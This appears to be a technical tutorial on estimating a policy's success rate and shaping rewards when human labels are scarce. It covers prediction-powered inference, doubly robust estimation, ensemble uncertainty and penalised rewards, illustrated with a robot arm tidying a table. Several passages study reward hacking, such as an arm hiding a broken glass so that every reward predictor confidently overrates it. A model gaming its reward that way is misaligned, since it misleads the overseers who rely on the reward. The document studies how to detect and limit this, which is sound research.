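Suppose the raters give an episode a payoff of 1 if the table ends up tidy and 0 if it doesn't. The policy's average payoff is then its success rate. The arm runs 1,000 episodes under one policy, the raters score a random 100 of them, and the predictor predicts a payoff between 0 and 1 for every episode. For now, assume that the predictor was trained on earlier labels and on none of these 100 episodes.

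The average true payoff on the labelled episodes is 0.50. The average prediction is 0.58 on the labelled episodes and 0.60 on the unlabelled ones. This gives three estimates:

- The labelled-only mean ignores the predictions: 0.50.
- The plug-in mean treats the predictions for the unlabelled episodes as true payoffs: 0.60.
- The corrected estimate adds the average residual (true payoff minus prediction) on the labelled episodes to the plug-in mean: 0.60 + (0.50 − 0.58) = 0.52.

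The predictor overrated the labelled episodes by 0.08 on average. Because the raters scored episodes chosen at random, the predictor probably overrates the other 900 by about as much, so the corrected estimate subtracts 0.08. The same estimate can be written as 0.50 + (0.60 − 0.58). The predictions suggest that the labelled episodes happened to be slightly worse than the rest, so this form adds 0.02 to their average payoff.

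*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extends this correction to other quantities, including medians and regression coefficients. Its confidence intervals require no assumptions about how the predictor works or how accurate it is, but the predictor must be independent of the labels used for the correction. In the basic version, the labelled and unlabelled cases must also come from the same population.

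### How precise each estimate is

The variance of an average of n independent numbers is the variance of one number divided by n. The standard error is the square root of the result and measures the typical size of the random error. Suppose the variance is 0.25 for the true payoffs, 0.16 for the predictions and 0.09 for the residuals. With 100 labelled and 900 unlabelled episodes, the standard errors are

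labelled-only: √(0.25/100) = 0.050

plug-in: √(0.16/900) = 0.013

corrected: √(0.09/100 + 0.16/900) = 0.033.

The corrected estimate adds an average over the labelled episodes to an average over the unlabelled ones. Without the predictions, the raters would have to score about 230 episodes to get the same precision, about 130 more than they did.

The plug-in mean looks the most precise, but its standard error leaves out the predictor's systematic error. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.57 to 0.63, although the labels suggest that the predictor scores episodes about 0.08 too high. With 90,000 unlabelled episodes, the standard error would fall to 0.0013 but the systematic error would remain, making the interval more misleading.

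More recordings don't improve the corrected estimate much either. Even with unlimited recordings, its standard error can't fall below √(0.09/100) = 0.030, because the average residual still comes from only 100 scored episodes. Scoring another 100 episodes would reduce the error to 0.025.

### When the predictions are useless

Now suppose the predictions have the same variance as before but are unrelated to the true payoffs. The residual variance is then the sum of the two variances, 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41, and the standard error of the corrected estimate is

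√(0.41/100 + 0.16/900) = 0.065.

The estimate is still right on average, but the correction makes it only as precise as a mean of 58 labels, although it uses 100.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, prevent this loss by multiplying the predictions by a coefficient λ:

estimate = (mean payoff, labelled) + λ · (mean prediction, unlabelled − mean prediction, labelled).

Setting λ = 0 gives the labelled-only mean and λ = 1 the corrected estimate. Under random labelling, the two mean predictions have the same expected value, so their difference is zero on average and any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased. This makes it possible to choose λ purely for precision. With y for the true payoff, f for the prediction, n labelled and N unlabelled episodes, the variance is

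[Var(y) − 2λ·Cov(y, f) + λ²·Var(f)] / n + λ²·Var(f) / N.

The covariance, Cov(y, f), measures how far payoffs and predictions rise and fall together. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best coefficient:

λ* = Cov(y, f) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(f)].

In the original example, the covariance is (0.25 + 0.16 − 0.09)/2 = 0.16, so λ* is 0.16/(1.11 × 0.16) = 0.9. The estimate becomes 0.518, and its standard error hardly changes. If the predictions are unrelated to the payoffs, the covariance and λ* are both 0, and the estimate equals the labelled-only mean.

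| Standard error | Useful predictions | Unrelated predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled-only mean | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Corrected estimate, λ = 1 | 0.033 | 0.065 |
| Corrected estimate, best λ | 0.033 | 0.050 |

Putting λ* back into the variance formula shows how good the predictions have to be. If ρ is the correlation between predictions and payoffs, the smallest possible variance is

Var(y)/n · [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)].

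The correlation in the example is 0.8, which removes 58% of the variance. Halving the standard error would require a correlation of about 0.91. A correlation of 0.3 would remove only 8% of the variance, so a mediocre predictor helps little here, even with the best coefficient.

In practice, the designers have to estimate λ* from the same 100 labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the tuned estimate is at least as precise as the labelled-only mean in large samples. In their simulations, the tuned estimate was almost never worse than either λ = 0 or λ = 1, and it clearly beat both when the predictions were moderately noisy.

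The underlying idea is much older. In computer simulation, the method of control variates estimates an unknown average by also measuring a related quantity whose average is known. It then adjusts the estimate based on the difference between the related quantity's sample average and its known average. Here the related quantity is the prediction, and its average comes from the unlabelled episodes. Survey statisticians call the version with λ = 1 the "difference estimator".

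### Why the residuals need fresh labels

So far, the predictor was trained without the 100 labels. If those labels are the whole budget, they must be used both to fit the predictor and to correct its estimate. Suppose the designers train a neural network on all 100 and it memorises them. Every residual is then zero, so the corrected estimate equals the plug-in mean. The estimated bias would be zero and the standard error 0.013, however badly the network scored the other 900 episodes. If the network only partly memorises the labels, the residuals are still too small, but the problem is milder.

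The simplest solution is to fit the predictor to 50 labels and calculate the residuals on the other 50. But this raises the standard error to √(0.09/50 + 0.16/900) = 0.044, barely better than the 0.050 from ignoring the predictor. The error would be even higher if a predictor trained on 50 labels were less accurate than the one in the example.

Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, use every label for both purposes. For the robot arm, their method would work like this:

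1. Divide the 100 labelled episodes at random into ten groups of ten.
2. Train ten predictors, each on nine of the groups.
3. Calculate each episode's residual with the one predictor that didn't train on it.
4. Score the 900 unlabelled episodes with all ten predictors and average the results.
5. Add the average residual to the average prediction.

Each predictor still trains on 90 labels, but its residuals come only from labels it has not seen. Zrnic and Candès tested the method by estimating the share of the Amazon rainforest lost between 2000 and 2015, using satellite images and between 319 and 957 expensive labels. It gave narrower confidence intervals than splitting the labels did, and the intervals varied less from one random split to the next.

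According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the earlier variance formula still holds approximately if the separately trained predictors become more alike as the number of labels grows. Neural networks trained on 90 episodes each may still differ a lot. With so few labels, a small model on top of an existing image network is probably safer than a network trained from scratch.

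### When the labels are not a random sample

If active labelling gives raters mostly episodes that are difficult for the predictor, the labelled episodes don't represent the full set, and their average residual is a biased estimate of the average over all episodes.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 episodes involve a glass and 800 don't. A program gives each glass episode a 25% chance of being selected for labelling and each of the others a 6.25% chance, so the raters expect about 50 of each kind. The predictor overrates glass episodes by 0.24 and the others by 0.04. Over all 1,000 episodes, it overrates by 0.2 × 0.24 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.08. But among the labelled episodes, half of which involve a glass, it overrates by 0.14. If the mean prediction is 0.60, correcting this by the plain average residual would give an estimate of 0.46 instead of 0.52.

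Inverse-probability weighting fixes this by dividing each residual by the probability that the program would select the episode. A labelled glass episode then counts as 4 episodes, and any other labelled episode as 16. The weighted average is (50 × 4 × 0.24 + 50 × 16 × 0.04)/1,000 = 0.08, which is correct. The general formula for M episodes is

estimate = (1/M) · Σ [fᵢ + (sᵢ/πᵢ) · (yᵢ − fᵢ)].

Here πᵢ is the probability of selecting episode i, and sᵢ is 1 if the raters scored it and 0 if they didn't. Since sᵢ equals 1 with probability πᵢ, the ratio sᵢ/πᵢ is 1 on average. The two predictions in each term therefore cancel on average and leave the true payoff yᵢ, no matter how bad the predictions are.

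Weighting doesn't work for an episode whose selection probability is zero, because its residual can never be observed. If the program selected only glass episodes, the estimate would correct their share of the error, 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.048, and come out at 0.55. An error of 0.032 would remain no matter how many glass episodes the raters scored.

Very small selection probabilities cause a different problem. If the program selects an episode with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the predictor is completely wrong about it, the residual of −1 gets a weight of 1,000, and this one label lowers the estimated success rate by 1.0.

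In *Active Statistical Inference* (2024), Zrnic and Candès choose the selection probabilities to make the estimate as precise as possible. The ideal probability is proportional to the expected size of the predictor's error, which users of the method can only guess. If the predictor is confident but wrong, the guessed error will be close to zero where labels matter most. The method therefore mixes the chosen probabilities with uniform random sampling. With an even mix and a budget of 100 labels for 1,000 episodes, every episode has at least a 5% chance of selection, and no single label can move the estimate by more than 0.02. In the paper's experiments on opinion surveys, census records and protein data, the method could use over 80% fewer labels than estimation without a predictor.

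### Doubly robust estimates

These calculations assume that the designers know the selection probabilities. If the raters watched whatever recordings looked interesting, someone has to estimate afterwards how likely each episode was to receive a score.

In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) studied what happens when these estimates are wrong. In one of their examples, a website operator shows a visitor some advertisements and doesn't learn how the visitor would have responded to the others. To evaluate a new policy for choosing advertisements, the operator can use old records and either predict the missing rewards with a model or weight the recorded rewards by inverse probabilities. A doubly robust estimate combines the two as in the formula above, with the old policy's choice of advertisement taking the place of the selection for labelling.

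Let Δ be the error in the predicted reward and δ the relative error in the assumed probability. Applied to the robot arm, the bias of each method is

predictions alone: average of Δ

weighting alone: average of (true reward × δ)

doubly robust: average of (Δ × δ).

Suppose the predictor is 0.08 too high everywhere, the assumed probabilities are off by 10%, and the true success rate is 0.52. The bias is 0.08 for predictions alone and 0.052 for weighting alone, but only 0.008 for the doubly robust estimate. If either error is zero, the doubly robust estimate has no bias. When a program draws the episodes to be labelled and records the probabilities it used, the error in the probabilities is zero, so the predictor's errors cannot bias the doubly robust estimate.

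Dudík and colleagues tested this on nine public classification datasets. They hid the results of all but one randomly chosen answer per case, then compared the estimates with the truth. Estimates that used the predictions directly were far off. The other two methods were unbiased, and the doubly robust estimate had the smaller random error.

### Recent uses in robotics and language models

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied the correction to a real robot arm. Their labels came from hardware trials and their predictions from a physics simulator. For some objects, they ran both the real trial and its simulated counterpart to measure the simulator's errors, and for many more they ran only the simulation.

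The researchers wanted to know how well a policy that had learned to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate would handle about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Adding simulations of 700 more objects to real results for 60 reduced the average width of the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.160. The method needed over 25% fewer real trials than real trials alone would have needed for the same precision.

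The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With the best coefficient, the variance formula above predicts an interval about 28% narrower, twice the reported improvement. Part of the difference is probably because the reported intervals are valid for any number of trials, not just for large samples. The width of such intervals depends on the range of possible values, which the correction increases.

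In a second test, the researchers evaluated a general-purpose robot model, π₀, with objects in four starting positions, one harder than the others. The correlation was 0.59, and the method saved over 20% of the trials. When they left out the hard position, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and the simulations no longer helped. The simulations had captured the difference between the hard position and the easy ones, but not the smaller differences among the easy ones. The robot arm's reward predictor could stop being useful in a similar way during training. If it detects only obvious failures, its correlation with the true payoffs will fall once the policy stops making them.

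*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) estimates a single policy's performance within 100 real trials by choosing which combinations of camera viewpoint, table height and object position to test.

The correction can also be applied during training. Each training update follows a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network's weights reduces the loss fastest. The gradient is an average over examples, so true labels can correct a gradient computed from predicted labels. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models and the reward predictors used to train them. It also points out that, as described earlier, when there are few true labels, adding predicted labels can't reduce the random error of an unbiased correction below a certain level.

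Their solution is to apply only part of the correction. If B is the bias of the predictions and S the variance in the true labels that the predictions can't account for, the best fraction with unlimited unlabelled data is

a = B² / (B² + S/n).

For the robot arm's success rate, S is 0.09 and n is 100. With a bias of 0.08, a is 0.88, and the typical error falls only from 0.030 to 0.028. With a bias of 0.01, a is 0.10, and the typical error is less than 0.01. The bias B is unknown, and the 100 residuals estimate it with a standard error of 0.03, too imprecise to distinguish a bias of 0.01 from one of 0.04. Frankel and colleagues estimate the necessary quantities repeatedly during training and report better results than with unbiased corrections, on models of up to 3 billion parameters. A small bias may be worth accepting in a training update, but it is harder to justify in a published success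 rate, because an ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for it.

The reinforcement learning version recalculates the fraction at every step from fresh attempts that both the trusted source and the predictor have scored. The robot arm also needs fresh residuals whenever its policy changes, because the 0.08 figure holds only for the policy that produced the labelled episodes.

### The average can be right while single episodes are wrong

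Suppose the arm pushes a broken glass behind the rack, and the predictor gives the episode 0.90 when the true payoff is 0. If the designers subtracted the average error of 0.08 from every prediction, this episode would still get 0.82. It would still rank above an episode with a properly tidied table and an original prediction of 0.85, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the order.

For the same reason, subtracting the constant doesn't help a training algorithm that compares each episode's predicted payoff with the average prediction. Both numbers fall by 0.08, so the algorithm reinforces the same actions as before. The corrected average can show that the policy succeeds less often than the predicted payoffs imply, but not which of the 900 unlabelled episodes the policy should stop imitating. To limit the damage from a single bad prediction, the algorithm needs some measure of how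 reliable each prediction is.

Correcting each kind of episode separately gives a little more detail but quickly leaves few labels for each one. If broken glass appears in 5% of episodes, a random sample of 100 contains about five of them. With the same residual variance as before, the standard error of their average residual is √(0.09/5) = 0.13, larger than the error of 0.08 that the designers set out to correct.

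The correction also inherits any mistakes in the labels, such as those that the camera angle caused in OpenAI's simulated grasping task.

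## Giving uncertain reward estimates less weight

The robot arm's reward predictor predicts a reward for every recording, including recordings unlike any that the raters scored. Some of these predictions are little better than guesses. If the training program can estimate each prediction's uncertainty, it can give the uncertain ones less weight when training the policy.

### Model uncertainty and label noise

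Suppose the predictor estimates the probability that a rater would call a table tidy, and it gives 0.5 to two tables. On the first, all the cups are in the rack but some are upside down. Half of the raters accept this and half don't, so 0.5 is correct and more labels won't change it. This is label noise. The second table has a teapot on it, and no labelled episode contains a teapot. Here 0.5 only reflects a lack of evidence, and a few labels would probably settle the question. This is model uncertainty. (The literature also calls the two "aleatoric" and "epistemic" uncertainty.)

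Several separately trained predictors can tell these cases apart. Suppose they all give the first table 0.5, but half of them give the second table 0.05 and the other half 0.95. If pᵢ is the estimate of predictor i and p̄ is the average estimate, the variance of a yes-or-no label splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ.

The first term on the right is label noise and the second is model uncertainty. The equation is 0.25 = 0.25 + 0 for the upside-down cups and 0.25 = 0.0475 + 0.2025 for the teapot.

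A policy that maximises average payoff only needs to discount rewards for model uncertainty, because 0.5 is already the right average for a table that splits the raters evenly. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also discounts them for rater disagreement, on the grounds that human labels are inconsistent as well as scarce. This makes sense if raters disagree because some of them are making mistakes, but if they have different tastes, the discount steers the arm away from tables that half of them like.

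The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice, because noisy labels make the predictor less certain. When Coste, Anwar and colleagues reversed a quarter of their labels in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), their predictors disagreed with each other much more from the start of policy training.

### Measuring model uncertainty

The most common method is an ensemble, a set of K predictors trained for the same task. Their mean serves as the reward estimate and their standard deviation as the uncertainty:

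μ = (1/K) · Σ fᵢ and σ = √[(1/K) · Σ (fᵢ − μ)²].

The predictors have to differ in some way, or σ will always be zero. Researchers usually start each one from different random weights, and some also train each on a different random sample of the labels. Gleave and Irving (2022) did both for language models in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, although all their predictors began as copies of one pretrained model.

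An ensemble of five needs no extra labels, but training and running it takes five times the computing of a single predictor. Sharing most of the network between members reduces the computing needed. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one network with three output layers performed about as well as three separate networks. Another option is to give each member its own small set of extra weights throughout a shared network, a technique called LoRA. According to the literature review in *UMM-RM* (2025), LoRA ensembles protected better against reward hacking (behaviour that exploits the predictor's errors) than ensembles that differed only in their output layers.

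Ensembles trained on comparisons need an extra step, because comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point. If one predictor scores two answers 2 and 1 and another scores them 12 and 11, they agree on which answer is better and by how much, yet the standard deviation of their scores for each answer is 5. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solved this by adding a small multiple of (f(better) + f(worse))² to the loss, which pulls the average of each pair of predictions towards zero.

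Dropout needs only one trained network, so training takes about as much compute as for one predictor. The program scores each recording K times, each time switching off a new random selection of the network's internal units. The spread of the K outputs replaces ensemble disagreement as the measure of uncertainty. Scoring takes up to K times as much compute, but far less if only the last layer uses dropout, because the program can then run the earlier layers once and reuse the result.

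A Bayesian treatment of the last layer is cheaper still. The network turns a recording into a list of features z, and the last layer multiplies them by weights θ to get the prediction θᵀz. Instead of choosing one best θ, the method calculates how widely θ could vary and still fit the labels. For numerical scores, the resulting uncertainty is proportional to

σ = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = νI + Σ zⱼzⱼᵀ.

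The sum runs over the labelled items, I is the identity matrix, and ν reflects how certain the weights were before training. Suppose the only feature is 1 if the table has a teapot and 0 otherwise, and ν is 1. After n labelled teapots, σ is proportional to 1/√(1 + n), so three labels halve it and 99 reduce it to a tenth of its initial value. The method needs one network and one matrix calculation. But the formula treats the features as fixed, so if the network represents teapots and cups by the same features, labelling cups will also lower σ for teapots, even if no rater has ever scored a teapot.

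The fourth method, conformal prediction, measures the predictor's errors on held-out labels. Suppose the designers have 50 held-out scores on a continuous scale and want a range that contains the true score nine times out of ten. They divide each prediction's absolute error by its σ, sort the 50 results and take the 46th smallest. If it is 2.5, the range for a new episode is μ ± 2.5σ. This works even if the original σ was far too small. However, it uses labels that could otherwise have trained the predictor, and the guarantee holds only if new episodes resemble the held-out ones, which stops being true as the policy changes.

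*RewardUQ* (2026) compares ensembles, dropout and the Bayesian last layer on language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. No method was best throughout, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. This was especially true for methods that keep the features fixed, which did much better with a model already trained to judge answers than with a general-purpose one. The comparison covers only the quality of the estimates, not policies trained on them.

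### Four ways to use the uncertainty in training

Suppose five predictors score two of the robot arm's unlabelled episodes.

- Episode A gets 0.80, 0.82, 0.78, 0.81 and 0.79, with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.014.
- Episode B gets 0.95, 0.60, 1.00, 0.75 and 0.95, with a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.152.

Without any adjustment, B ranks higher. From the corrected estimate in the previous section, the designers know that the policy's average payoff is about 0.52. Let m stand for this average, and let w be a weight that falls as uncertainty grows:

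w = s²/(s² + σ²).

Here s is the typical distance of an episode's true expected payoff from the average, which the example sets to 0.2. The weight is then 0.995 for A and 0.635 for B. The four schemes are

- subtract: payoff = μ − kσ
- scale: learning signal = w · (μ − m)
- shrink: payoff = wμ + (1 − w)m
- drop: payoff = μ if σ is below a threshold, otherwise leave the episode out.

The learning signal is the amount by which an episode's reward exceeds the average, and it determines how strongly training reinforces the episode's actions. Without scaling, it would be 0.28 for A and 0.33 for B.

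| Scheme | A | B | Assumption | Episodes that lose out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract, k = 1 | 0.786 | 0.698 | predictions are too high where predictors disagree | all unfamiliar ones, good or bad |
| Scale | 0.279 | 0.210 | the sign of the signal is usually right | none in particular, but the policy learns less from unfamiliar ones |
| Shrink | 0.799 | 0.730 | unfamiliar episodes are average on the whole | unfamiliar ones with high predictions |
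| Drop, threshold 0.10 | 0.80 | left out | the remaining episodes cover the task | rare situations |

Subtracting one standard deviation reverses the order of A and B, and any k above 0.36 would do the same.

Scaling and shrinking give the same result here, because 0.799 − 0.52 = 0.279 and 0.730 − 0.52 = 0.210. They differ when the algorithm compares an episode with something other than m. Suppose it compares B with other attempts at the same easy table, which average 0.80. Scaling gives B a small positive signal of 0.635 × 0.05 = 0.03. Shrinking gives 0.730 − 0.80 = −0.07, so training discourages B. Shrinking also raises the estimate for unfamiliar episodes that look bad, which is risky if the policy has found a new way to fail.

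Dropping episodes is the simplest scheme, but it can remove a whole category of them. If the predictors disagree about every episode with a teapot, the policy will train only on episodes without one.

### The price of a large penalty

Suppose that in episode B the arm picked up two cups at once for the first time, and that a rater would have given it the full payoff of 1. With k = 1, the penalised payoff is 0.70, still above the average of 0.52, so training reinforces the new technique, though less than it should. With k = 2, the payoff is 0.55, and training barely reinforces the technique. With k = 3, the payoff is 0.39, which is below the average, so training makes the arm less likely to pick up two cups at once again. Episode A, an ordinary run, still gets 0.76.

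The penalty can also perpetuate itself. Once the arm stops using the technique, the raters receive no new recordings of it, so the predictors never learn that it works. But the same five predictions could come from an episode in which the arm hides a broken glass, and then k = 3 would be the better choice. The designers can't distinguish these cases from the disagreement alone.

Coste and colleagues used two related penalties. The first takes the lowest prediction in the ensemble, which gives 0.78 for A and 0.60 for B. The second subtracts a multiple of the variance. Variances are small on a scale from 0 to 1, so subtracting the variance once leaves B at 0.827, still ahead of A. A multiplier that works for standard deviations can therefore be far too small for variances.

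Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive these rules from one formula:

payoff = −β · log(average of exp(−fᵢ/β)).

As β increases from zero, the result moves from the lowest prediction towards the mean. In between, it is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. With β = 0.1, A gets 0.799 and B gets 0.735. In the derivation, β also sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to its starting point, so the designers don't have to choose a separate multiplier for the uncertainty. But the formula still assumes that the spread of the predictions is an accurate measure of that uncertainty.

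### Zero rewards and penalised rewards in offline learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on stored recordings without running the agent. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) trained no reward predictor and gave every unlabelled step a reward of zero, the lowest possible value in their tasks. This is the most pessimistic way to treat unlabelled recordings.

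Setting missing rewards to zero works better than one might expect. The zeros do limited harm if the labelled steps are a random sample (see the first section). If the unlabelled recordings show poor behaviour, zero is close to the true reward. Unlabelled recordings of excellent behaviour can also help, because offline algorithms keep the policy close to recorded behaviour and so partly imitate it whatever its reward.

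In a simulated maze, a policy reached the goal in 83% of attempts when the unlabelled recordings were given a reward of zero, in 17% when it was trained on the labelled recordings alone, and in none when it was trained with a reward predictor. Yu and colleagues suspected that the predictor had too few labels to generalise. Using zero also avoids overestimated rewards that the policy could exploit.

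Filling in missing rewards with zero did harm when the labelled recordings were mediocre and the unlabelled ones random. With Hopper, a one-legged robot, adding the unlabelled data lowered the score from 28.7 to 9.9, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. Using only the unlabelled steps with a high estimated value raised it to 33.2. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025), a study of which states to label, still fills in unknown rewards with zero or the lowest possible value.

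Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, placed zero labelling and reward prediction at the two ends of one scale. Their basic formula is

reward = max(μ − kσ, 0).

Setting k to 0 gives the plain prediction, and a very large k makes every uncertain reward zero. The experiments used ten predictors, replaced μ with their lowest prediction and set k automatically. k was 2.5 if the average predicted reward was 10% lower on the unlabelled recordings than on the labelled ones, and 0 if it was higher. The second case looks risky, because overrating the unlabelled recordings would remove part of the penalty on those predictions.

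The table shows Hu and colleagues' scores for two simulated robots, with 50,000 labelled steps and 100,000 unlabelled ones.

| Robot | Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Zero reward | Plain prediction | Penalised prediction | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | expert | random | 53.3 | 27.9 | 42.7 | 18.1 |
| Hopper | random | expert | 4.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 40.1 |
| Walker2d | expert | random | 25.7 | 2.7 | 39.5 | 22.6 |
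| Walker2d | random | expert | 0.4 | 95.3 | 101.4 | 15.8 |

Penalised prediction beat plain prediction in every row and zero rewards in all but the first. It also beat training on the true rewards in every row, so more accurate rewards can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the offline algorithm wasn't conservative enough, and the lower rewards made up for that.

The results for zero rewards conflict with those of Yu and colleagues, whose Hopper agent scored 95.9 when trained on random labelled data and expert unlabelled data. Yu and colleagues used ten times as many expert steps and a different offline algorithm. On the same four door and drawer tasks, they found that zero rewards worked better than a predictor, while Hu and colleagues found that the predictor worked better. Neither ranking seems safe to apply to a new task without testing.

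### What the guarantee assumes

Hu and colleagues also proved a limit on how far their method's policy can fall short of the best possible one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it has the form

shortfall ≤ a/√(N₀C₀ + N₁C₁) + b/√(N₀C₀).

N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled steps. C₀ and C₁ measure how well each set covers the situations that the best policy would encounter. If the unlabelled set is nine times as large as the labelled one and covers these situations equally well, adding it reduces the first term by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The second term doesn't change because, in this model, unlabelled steps contain information about how the world responds to actions but not about what the raters want.

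The limit holds with high probability under these conditions:

- The rewards, and the probabilities of what happens next, are linear functions of a known list of features.
- Both sets of recordings have positive coverage, so neither entirely misses something that the best policy would do.
- The penalty is large enough that the penalised reward almost never exceeds the true one.
- The policy comes from a particular offline algorithm that also penalises uncertainty about future rewards.

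The proof doesn't cover the robot arm's camera images, which don't come with a known list of features, or the neural networks in Hu and colleagues' experiments. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies the same kind of relabelling with kernel functions, which can represent curved as well as linear relationships.

### Testing ensembles against over-optimisation

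Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the predicted reward but lowers the true one. Coste and colleagues tested whether ensembles prevent it in language models. In place of human raters, they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to produce preference labels for pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. They then trained five much smaller predictors on these labels, using the same data for each and varying only the random seed.

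In one test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and the ensemble picked the one it scored highest. With a quarter of the labels reversed, the answers picked by averaging the five predictions eventually got worse as the number of candidates grew. They did not get worse when the ensemble used the lowest of the five predictions or penalised variance among them. In the end, all three ensemble methods performed up to 75% better than single predictors.

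Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The penalties reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small additional penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a single predictor, this additional penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. During training with noisy labels, disagreement within the ensemble grew about 2.5 times under the plain average but only by about 20% under the variance penalty, which had kept the policy in regions where the predictors agreed. Four or five predictors were enough, and most reasonable penalty sizes worked.

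Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using comparisons made by people. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and trained five reward predictors from each model. All 25 predictors of a given size were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But once a policy had trained on one predictor, the others often scored the policy's answers differently, especially those that came from a different pretrained model.

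They then compared ensembles on a summarisation task by picking the best of many candidate summaries, using a larger predictor to judge whether the picks beat the starting model's summaries. Summaries picked by the largest single predictors won 85.3% of the time on average. The win rate was 87.3% with five predictors from one pretrained model and 90% with five from different pretrained models. In these tests, the choice of predictors mattered more than the penalty formula used to combine their scores. The formula made little difference, and the plain mean was usually at or near the top.

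### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) combines conformal prediction with scaling to give less weight to attempts with uncertain rewards. This addresses a weakness of algorithms that compare several attempts at the same question. If three sound attempts get rewards of 0.6 and an overrated one gets 1.0, the average is 0.7, so training reinforces the overrated attempt and discourages the other three. The paper reports less reward hacking than with the standard algorithm on three public preference datasets.

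The method in "Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking", which also discounts for label noise, reduced reward hacking by 93.6% in small grid worlds. It kept safety violations near zero with up to 30% noise in the labels. Grid worlds are far simpler than language or camera images, so the percentage is weak evidence of how well the method would work for the robot arm.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) takes a different approach and measures distance instead of disagreement. Let h be the features of a new answer, v a reference point and Σ the covariance of the features in the starting model's answers. The penalty is proportional to

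√[(h − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − v)].

An answer gets a large penalty if its features lie far from v along directions where the starting model's answers hardly vary. This can happen even if every predictor confidently gives it the same high score.

### When all predictors make the same mistake

Predictors can agree and still be wrong, as in the episode with broken glass behind the rack. Suppose five predictors give this episode 0.90, 0.91, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.90 because the visible part of the table looks perfect. The true payoff is 0, but the standard deviation of their estimates is only 0.006. Subtracting it from the mean leaves 0.894, the weight w stays above 0.99, and no reasonable threshold would drop the episode.

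Each predictor's error has a part that all the predictors share and a part of its own. The standard deviation σ measures only the second part. Adding more predictors makes the estimate of σ more precise but does not reduce the shared error. Shared errors can come from mistakes in the labels, a camera that doesn't show the important detail, or a pretrained model that all the predictors started from.

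Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models shared several errors even when they were pretrained separately. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Models trained to improve summary quality wrote summaries twice as long, while models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. The ensembles rewarded all these changes because their members did.

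Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the members of an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases but can agree on a wrong estimate far from the training data, where they all extend the same pattern. If slightly longer summaries were better in the labelled examples, all five predictors may rate an extremely long one highly. Dropout can fail in the same way. A distance penalty would help with the long summary but not with the hidden glass, because that recording looks like a recording of any tidy table.

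### Checking the uncertainty on held-out labels

A useful σ should be larger where the predictor is more wrong. To check this, the designers could have raters score 90 randomly chosen episodes that no predictor has trained on, sort them by σ into three groups of 30, and compare each group's average prediction with its actual success rate. If the most certain group has an average prediction of 0.80 and a success rate of 0.77, while the least certain has 0.70 and 0.43, σ is informative. If the gap is about the same in all three groups, adjusting rewards by σ will mostly add noise. Groups work better than single episodes because each episode's payoff is 0 or 1, which differs from a prediction of 0.5 by 0.5 even when that prediction is correct. However, overrated and underrated episodes within a group can cancel out.

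With 30 episodes per group, each success rate has a standard error of about 0.08, so only large differences show up.

For predictors trained on comparisons, *RewardUQ* provides two kinds of measure. The expected calibration error sorts the comparisons into groups by predicted probability and averages the gaps:

error = Σ (share of comparisons in group) · |observed frequency − average predicted probability|.

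The other kind counts confident mistakes, which no weighting by σ can correct. A prediction is confident if the ranges μ ± kσ of the two items don't overlap. With k = 1, the range is 0.786 to 0.814 for episode A and 0.698 to 1.002 for episode B, so the ensemble's preference for B is not confident. If a rater preferred A, the mistake would be harmless for a method that ignores predictions that aren't confident.

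Serious errors in low-σ episodes are also hard to rule out. Showing that fewer than 1% of these episodes contain one takes about 300 clean labels, by the same calculation as for the manipulated score display. That is three times the robot arm's whole label budget, and the labelled episodes also have to come from the current policy.

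## Improving the predictor with unlabelled episodes

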